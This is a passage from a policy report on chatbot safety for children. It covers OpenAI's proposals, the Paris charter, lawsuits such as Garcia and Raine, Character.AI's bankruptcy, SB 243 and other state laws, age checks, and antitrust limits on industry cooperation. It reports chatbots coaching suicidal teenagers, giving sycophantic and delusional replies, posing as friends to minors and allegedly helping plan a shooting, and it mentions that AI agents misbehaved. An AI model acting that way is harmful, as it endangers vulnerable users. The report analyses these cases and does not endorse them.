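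In May, OpenAI followed with *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), asking regulators to require several of these measures by law and to ban manipulative design aimed at minors. Developers would have to publish their child-safety policies and, by default, alert linked parents when a teenager expresses suicidal intent. Users could appeal age predictions.

In June, before the G7 summit in France, OpenAI called for an international youth safety institute to share evidence and develop guidance. It also set out nine principles, including annual risk assessments, independent audits to common standards, and government enforcement. The G7 leaders then asked chatbot providers for default safety settings, parental controls and age checks, according to New Kerala (2026). These requests overlap with OpenAI's principles, but many others were asking for the same things.

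Several of these rules cover behaviour that the institute tested in ChatGPT:

| OpenAI's proposal | What the institute found |
|---|---|
| Apply protective settings when a user's age is in doubt | Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for a week, even after the user claimed to be 13 |
| Alert linked parents if a teenager expresses suicidal intent | No alerts on new accounts, and a few on older ones |
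| Do not let minors come to see the AI as a friend | ChatGPT still implied preferences, feelings and constant availability |
| Prohibit targeted advertising to young people | No adverts on the 13-year-olds' accounts, but the setting for personalised adverts was on by default and OpenAI's legal documents did not rule them out |

OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a law to do any of this. It could write the advertising ban into its own terms tomorrow.

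### The Paris charter

On 10 November 2026, the French presidency published a Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children (Élysée, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants*, 2026). It has sections on common principles, independent research, and methods for evaluating products and reporting the results. The coalition behind the charter began in July with 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026).

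OpenAI signed the charter and pledged $2 million to the coalition's research network. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* explains that researchers will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. This is a useful protection because a company that funds research could otherwise suppress unfavorable findings. OpenAI names no other signatory in its announcement, so the announcement is not evidence that rivals accepted the same terms.

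The charter is easily confused with other texts from the same Paris meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes promises about shutdown mechanisms. *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (The National, 2026) reports that dozens of governments, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a separate declaration on protecting children.

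The charter is a voluntary pledge, and OpenAI's blueprints are only suggestions to lawmakers. None of them binds Google, Meta or xAI. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and the same objection applies to the charter.

### Admit teenagers or keep them out

Developers disagree on whether teenagers should use their chatbots. OpenAI allows them from age 13 and argues that they benefit from having a good tutor. Google has versions of Gemini for teenagers and for younger children. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, and Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for under-18s.

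A company that excludes minors doesn't have to design a teenage version, but it protects only the minors it actually keeps out. A 15-year-old who lies about their age gets the adult product, without parental alerts or teen rules. Admitting teenagers lets a company offer suitable protections, but parents may trust the label "for Teens" more than they should, which is one of the institute's main complaints. Both policies depend on a reliable way to tell who is under 18, so a common standard for age checks would be useful for either. It would need to limit how often minors are classed as adults, how often adults are classed as minors, and how long a decision may take.

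### Raising the floor or avoiding stricter rules

OpenAI's proposals could raise the minimum standard, since other companies can copy them and lawmakers can turn them into requirements. They also give outsiders criteria for judging its products. The institute quoted OpenAI's rules for under-18s when it criticised ChatGPT for talking like a friend. Without those published rules, OpenAI could more easily have dismissed the criticism as a matter of taste.

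There are also reasons to suspect OpenAI of self-interest. Axios reported that OpenAI was trying to get ahead of criticism and shape the norms for teenagers' use. The European blueprint recommends parental controls "like those now available in ChatGPT", which some rivals would have to build. Predicting age from behaviour may also be easier for a company with over a billion users than for a small one. OpenAI asks Europe to maintain a legal distinction between AI tools and other digital services, which could keep rules designed for social media from applying to chatbots.

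Others want stricter rules. Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reports the French president's call for a ban, and 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* describes a campaign for compulsory tests. In its European blueprint, OpenAI accepts that developers should test their under-18 policies before release, but doesn't ask for outside testers. It added independent audits in June, but neither document sets a pass mark or says that failing products should stay off the market.

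The charge that OpenAI is trying to pre-empt stricter rules is therefore plausible but unproven. Its proposals have become more demanding since November 2025, and it now supports audits and enforcement. A company that only wanted to delay regulation would probably have left those out. Whether OpenAI opposes bills that go further than its own list will be better evidence.

Lawmakers can adopt OpenAI's list and add two things it lacks, a pass mark and an outside test before launch. Such a rule would have changed what happened on 18 August, when OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders that did not start working until 10 September.

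## Lawsuits against chatbot makers and the state laws that followed

Courts and legislatures can impose safety rules on companies that haven't adopted any voluntarily. American families began suing chatbot makers in 2024, and New York and California passed the first chatbot laws in 2025. Many other states followed in 2026.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known early case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links his breakdown to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. She alleged product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust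 enrichment and deceptive trade practices.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company cited many earlier cases in which courts had dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. It also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would violate its users' right to receive speech.

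In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. Character.AI had compared its chatbots to media protected by the First Amendment, but Conway objected that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was therefore "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", reports Middle Tennessee State University's site on the First Amendment. She did let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

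The judge declined to decide, before hearing evidence, whether the chatbot's output was speech. Some accounts overstate this ruling. *Courthouse News* reported that she had found the output not to be speech, and the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* goes nearly as far. She did accept that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot, because its design determines what it writes.

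The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. According to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, Character.AI settled Garcia's case in January 2026, reportedly together with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The settlement spared the families a long trial, but it also means an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. Other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

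### How product liability could set a common standard

Most of these lawsuits rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products. Two kinds of defect matter most for chatbots.

In many states, a product has a design defect if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

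A maker fails to warn if it knew or should have known about a risk and did not adequately tell users. For example, parents who linked their accounts to a teenager's ChatGPT account could complain that OpenAI's help page did not mention the three-hour wait before alerts work. A warning does not always excuse a dangerous design, so a notice that characters are fictional may not protect a company that could cheaply have stopped the characters from encouraging self-harm.

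Plaintiffs in product liability suits can use one company's good practice as evidence against its rivals. If a teenager comes to harm after using a chatbot whose maker knew the user's age but never gave it to the model, the family's lawyers could cite *SAFE-Teen*, which found a large improvement when the prompt included the user's age. Adding the age would be a very cheap alternative design. The company could reply that the test used a different model, or an API instead of the live app, which is one reason courts would benefit from a common test of live products.

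Showing that a failure is common across the industry is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners had fitted radios, but the court still held these owners liable because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Chatbots from every developer often miss indirect signs of suicide risk, and the same reasoning could apply to that failure if a workable fix exists.

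Liability is a slow and uneven way to make rules, though. Someone has to suffer a serious injury first, and the family then has to prove that the chatbot helped cause it. That is hard to prove in suicide cases, because suicide usually has several causes. A settlement may change how one company behaves without establishing what the law requires of the others.

### Whether Section 230 protects chatbots

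Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, could block many of these claims. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network.

Whether this immunity covers a chatbot depends on who provided the words. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges text from the internet in response to the user's prompt, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. Plaintiffs would reply that the company's model composed the sentences, and that a company loses immunity for content it helps to create. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger for a reply that no website contains, such as personal encouragement to a suicidal user, than for one that merely quotes a web page. Character.AI falls in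 between, because users write the descriptions of many characters and the company's model generates their lines.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over the product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The court reasoned that the claim concerned the company's own product and not anything a user had posted. A claim about missing parental alerts or age checks could work the same way.

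Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her ruling did not resolve the question. A broad reading of Section 230 could weaken both the families' lawsuits and the state chatbot laws described below, because the statute overrides state laws that conflict with it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which they say coached him. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, the case shows why counting referrals is a poor measure of safety, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next.

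Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Private plaintiffs filed five, including a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law and its partners, which had already brought a dozen cases, filed four. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. A California court is coordinating many of the group's cases in a single proceeding, which should make rulings consistent at least within that state.

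The remaining eight complaints came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, but filed separately. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and a federal judge returned that case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Courts in nine states may therefore reach different conclusions on much the same claims.

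A deception claim is easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because the state only has to show that the company misled consumers. But it penalizes a company more directly for what it says about its product than for how the product behaves. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should promise less, which would make it harder to get the industry to make shared pledges.

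Another group of cases concerns violence against other people. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on the duty to warn could also matter for the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, though Canadian courts would not have to follow it.

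### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

In October 2025, after the first lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. This was a much larger change than OpenAI's teen protections, and it removed a popular feature from a group that used the app heavily.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that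 the filings describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Lawsuits therefore contributed to the failure of a company that was already losing money, but the company's explanations do not support the conclusion that safety measures ruined it.

Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. The attorneys general of 42 states and territories opposed the sale, saying that the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. A judge made the company reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the original $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

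Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The company now says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The objections may well have contributed to this decision. But the promise protects only minors whom the company has identified, so a teenager who registered as an adult could still have months of intimate chats transferred. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

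The bankruptcy also shows that liability can be a weak deterrent. The two bids total about 5% of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice describing a sale "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, so injured users would usually have to share what is left with other creditors instead of suing the new owner. In the earlier example about flattery, a 5% chance of paying 500 means an expected loss of only 5 for a company that has 100. Large damages may restrain OpenAI or Google, but a start-up with little money has less to fear. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companion apps to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers.

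### California's SB 243, duty by duty

California passed its companion chatbot act, SB 243, in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a product can do rather than how its maker advertises it, so it could well include ChatGPT. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and smart speakers. Critics cited by JCOTS worry that these exemptions might let mainstream chatbots avoid the law, though the word "only" makes that harder for a general chatbot that people also use for comfort.

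**Disclosure.** If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is not one. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. These duties are easy to meet, but they do little for users who know the chatbot is software and still become dependent on it.

**Suicide protocol.** A company may not operate a chatbot without maintaining a protocol to prevent it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it. The law does not set a maximum failure rate. In tests, ChatGPT for Teens sometimes left out a hotline when prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. It is unclear whether each such reply would break this law or whether having a protocol that usually works is enough.

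An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last requirement might not cover romantic or even erotic written roleplay.

The word "knows" also creates a bad incentive, because a company that avoids finding out users' ages has fewer duties. Courts will have to decide whether a company "knows" that a user is a minor when its software estimates that the user is probably 15.

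From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. But the number of referrals means little without the number of users who needed one. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals. If 11,000 users of the first chatbot and 40,000 users of the second expressed suicidal thoughts, the first failed to refer 9% of them and the second failed to refer 75%.

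An earlier version of the bill would have helped. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required regular independent audits and made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The final law contains neither the audits nor those two counts. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes made at the industry's request.

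Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The amount could depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If a chatbot failed to refer an injured user on 30 occasions, the minimum might be $30,000, or $1,000 if the court treated the defective protocol as a single violation. Complying with SB 243 does not protect a company from other claims.

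California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

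### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's law requires companion chatbot operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. Its disclosure rule is broader than SB 243's because operators must remind every user, including adults, that the chatbot is not human. Unlike SB 243, the law gives injured users no right to sue under it and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

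Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS reviewed the main bills in August 2026:

| Bill | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Age verification for companion apps, a ban on minors using them, and regular disclosures |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Disclosures, crisis referrals and three-hour break reminders for minors; blocks state laws on the same matters |
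| KIDS Act | Passed by the House | Disclosures, with crisis resources and three-hour break reminders for minors, as part of a wider online-safety bill |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. On minors, the European Parliament and the GUARD Act's sponsors are closer to each other than to California, which lets minors use companion chatbots with some protections.

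### What regulators asked the companies

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and companion-app makers such as Character Technologies. The attorneys general asked the companies to test for such replies before release and to let independent auditors publish their findings without company approval. They also asked the companies to notify users who had received harmful replies, much as they would notify customers after a data breach, and to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026.

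These requests were stricter than anything in SB 243, but the letter was not binding. OpenAI supported independent audits in the principles it published the following June. The letter is still useful as a shared norm because it made the same requests of companies that make general chatbots and companion apps, including companies that had signed few other pledges. A similar letter from 44 attorneys general in August 2025 had focused on children. With the October 2026 suits, several states have now taken companies to court.

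The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025. JCOTS reports that the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI. The companies had to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, limit harm to children, and inform parents of the risks. Unlike the attorneys general's letter, these orders are compulsory, but the inquiry is a study and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It could produce answers from competing companies to the same questions, which voluntary progress reports have not done. Publishing comparable figures from those answers would help parents and other regulators as well as the FTC.

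### Many state laws and attempts to override them

Legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies.

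The states' rules differ, but less than the number of bills suggests. JCOTS found that several states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, had modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most proposals share requirements for disclosures, crisis referrals and extra protections for minors. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule, for instance by showing all users reminders as often as the strictest state requires. This doesn't work when the rules conflict, as when one state requires age verification and another limits the data a company may collect from minors. Vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" are also a problem, because each state's courts may interpret them differently and no specialist agency exists to clarify them.

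Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, would produce a single rule. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child-safety protections. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but JCOTS says that several states focused on minors because of the exemption. The exemption is a poor reason to leave out adults, some of whom have also suffered delusions or died by suicide after using chatbots.

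The SAFE BOTs Act would override state laws more directly. Uniform rules would be easier to follow, and a national minimum would also protect children in states that have done nothing. But if Congress sets a weak rule and forbids states to exceed it, states could not keep or pass stronger protections. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would avoid that, though some differences between state laws would remain.

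Free-speech challenges could undo either kind of law. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak, so users might challenge limits on what chatbots can discuss with them. A rule requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human is probably easier to defend than one forbidding romantic conversation. It is too early to know how courts will treat design rules such as compulsory breaks, which affect how long people can talk without restricting the subject.

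### Age checks and bans

Many of the stricter proposals depend on knowing who is under 18. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying age verification and bans from social media policy, where those measures cut children off from benefits without addressing specific risks. Verifying everyone would also inconvenience adults. If 10 million people in a state used chatbots and one million of them were minors, nine million adults would have to prove their age.

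The privacy objection to age checks is serious, and Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens it. Identity documents collected for these checks can leak, and if a company fails, its user data may be auctioned. Combined with chat logs, the documents would link people's most private conversations to their legal names.

Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents could set it once on a child's phone or computer, and the operating system would signal to apps that the user is underage without revealing anything else. Under the proposal, Congress would require apps with age-restricted content to check for the flag and block underage users from that content. Chatbots could also use the flag to switch on their teen rules.

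But the flag would be optional. Child-safety advocates can reasonably object that parents who don't know about a risk won't set a control against it, and that a teenager may use a friend's phone. Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts shows that controls can also fail when parents use them. The organisation has argued that no one under 18 should use companion apps, and 5Rights Foundation and its allies want compulsory safety tests so that protection does not depend on parents. JCOTS reached a similar conclusion about voluntary measures, though it did not endorse a particular method of checking age.

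Ambrose also advises against time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, though the advice on sycophancy is hard to reconcile with the evidence on delusional spirals. But ITIF does support more research, industry standards and rules for conversations about child suicide, so the two sides agree on some measures despite their disagreement over bans. A reasonable compromise would require strict age checks only for products designed for romance or sex, and require general chatbots to use a device flag and to act when a user says they are a child.

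### When safety data becomes evidence

Companies would learn faster if they shared reports of serious failures, including near misses. But plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, and a report about an earlier incident can prove that the company knew of the danger. Proof of that knowledge supports a failure-to-warn claim and can increase damages. Public admissions are even easier to use. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October complaints cite OpenAI's disclosures about an incident in which its AI agents misbehaved.

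Fixing a fault can also create legal risk. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove that the original product was defective. California's version of that rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, which plaintiffs can win without proving carelessness. Lawyers in the California cases might therefore try to use OpenAI's newer teen protections to show that a safer design was always possible. OpenAI would still be unwise to withhold those protections, since another injury after a known failure would look much worse.

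A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem in American health care. Hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient-safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court, though they can still get the patient's own medical records. A similar law for chatbots could protect what a company writes for a shared incident database but not the original conversations, test results or internal warnings. Families could still find out what a chatbot told their child, and a rival company might learn about the fault before it harmed another child.

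## Antitrust law and agreements on safety

A shared database of chatbot failures would require rival companies to agree on what to report and to whom. AI companies have complained for years that antitrust law makes them wary of cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what competitors may do together.

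### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts treat some agreements more harshly than others. A few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide customers, are illegal per se, which means courts do not ask why the competitors made them or whether the prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefit to competition.

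A rule-of-reason case usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants win most of them.

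Courts give safety less weight in antitrust cases than most people would expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors may not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition and only Congress can make exceptions.

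So protecting children is not a defence on its own. Companies have a much better defence if they can argue that the agreement lets parents compare products, because that concerns how well the market works.

The law applies only if companies actually agree. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it acted alone, and its rivals were free to copy it. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Antitrust risk is therefore low for informal practice and legislation, the least and most formal kinds of shared norm, and higher for the pledges and standards in between.

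### Three imagined agreements

Suppose the largest chatbot companies are considering three agreements. The risk rises with how much each one limits what the companies sell.

| Agreement | What the companies give up | How a US court would probably judge it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results on a common crisis test | The option of hiding a bad score | Rule of reason, probably lawful | A pass mark that shuts out small rivals |
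| Share data on failures | Some secrecy | Rule of reason, depending on the data | Leaks of release dates, user numbers or prices |
| Withdraw romantic companions for minors together | A product that some customers want | Possibly illegal per se, and hard to defend otherwise | The agreement is itself a limit on sales |

Under a common crisis test, each company would still set its own prices, design its own product and decide how to respond to its score. The scores would give parents information they can't get now and give companies a new reason to compete on safety. Antitrust problems would arise only if the companies used the test to keep others out. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court later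 held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. A crisis test should therefore be open to every developer at a reasonable cost, and an independent body should set the pass mark.

Most of the data on failures that companies would want to share is harmless to competition, such as a report that a chatbot stops mentioning crisis lines after 60 messages and that a change to the system prompt fixed the problem. But a report could also reveal an unreleased model, its launch date or the number of people using it. Rivals who know one another's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to do so. An independent organisation could collect the reports and remove commercial details before passing them on. It would have to keep the model version and the length of the conversation, because the reports would be useless to engineers without them.

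The agreement would become riskier if the companies also promised to hold back any product with a reported fault until they had all fixed it, because that promise would limit what they sell.

If companies agreed not to offer romantic companions to minors, they would be agreeing not to sell something that some customers want. Felstead quotes a description of output restrictions as "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade". A court might condemn the agreement per se, or it might consider the companies' reasons first because the restriction is narrow and concerns children. Even then the companies would struggle, because their real reason would be that these products harm teenagers, which comes close to the argument that failed in *Professional Engineers*. They would do better to argue that parents trust all chatbots more, and buy more of them, when none of them flirts with children. That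 may be true.

The antitrust risk is smaller in practice than in legal doctrine, since few attorneys general would sue to overturn an agreement that keeps romantic chatbots away from children. Private plaintiffs are harder to predict. A start-up that sold only companion apps might well sue if the large companies persuaded app stores to enforce their agreement.

Television offers a precedent. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the American broadcasters' trade association over limits on advertising in its voluntary code. A court held in 1982 that one of the limits was illegal per se, and the association soon abandoned the code, which had also restricted advertising during children's programmes. In 1990 Congress gave the industry a three-year antitrust exemption to agree on guidelines for violence on television, and the three largest networks published joint standards in 1992.

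An agreement to make chatbots less flattering would also be risky, even if both the companies and their users gained from it. People tend to rate less flattering replies lower, so a plaintiff could argue that rivals had agreed to offer a worse product. A published sycophancy test would avoid most of this risk, because each company would decide for itself what to do about its score.

### The missing guidelines and the Forum's caution

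The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce federal antitrust law. In 2000 they published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead, the agencies considered them outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

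The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security reports that RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged them to cover cooperation on AI security, but that the agencies had issued no such guidance by the time a bill on the subject reached Congress in July 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of six large developers, has given the most concrete account of the effects of this uncertainty. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which one company trains a model on answers it has extracted from another company's model. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

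This testimony is fairly persuasive because distillation costs the Forum's members money, which gives them a strong commercial reason to stop it together. A lack of interest therefore can't easily explain their silence. The Just Security article, which supports an exemption, concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

The distillation example is much weaker evidence about agreements on how chatbots handle suicide risk or flatter users. To counter distillation, companies might have to cut off the same customers or jointly limit who can use a new model, which looks like an output restriction. They could compare scores on crisis tests without doing either. The Forum's members also already share some safety information under an agreement announced in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works.

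### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading developers to slow down together. Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day.

Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they bring a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers and seek damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

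They argue that slower progress is a hidden price rise. Subscribers pay partly for future improvements to the models, so if the companies agree to improve them more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. If the agreement made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people, they would lose $120 million in a year. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, so the companies could owe $360 million. Potential damages this large help explain why company lawyers are cautious even about agreements they could probably defend in court.

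The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected subscribers, because it was only days old and models take months to develop. That weakens their claim for damages more than their request for a court order.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the executives said about antitrust law. Amodei asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs present both statements as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It also doesn't allege that the safety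 concerns are fake, and has little need to, because the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for restraining competition in *Professional Engineers*.

It is harder to establish whether the companies agreed to anything. An executive who says "Dario is right" endorses an idea but does not necessarily promise a competitor to act on it. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, so the court will need to know what the three companies discussed.

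As of 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none had responded, and the court had not certified a class. Responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

A ruling against the companies would have little bearing on a shared crisis test, because such a test does not slow anyone's product. The suit could still discourage cooperation on consumer harms. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption. Yet they use Amodei's request for one as evidence of guilt, so other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

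### Officials' response to the waiver request

The request was badly received in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Ferguson's view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. A later Law360 headline was *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, where a "moat" is a company's protection against competitors.

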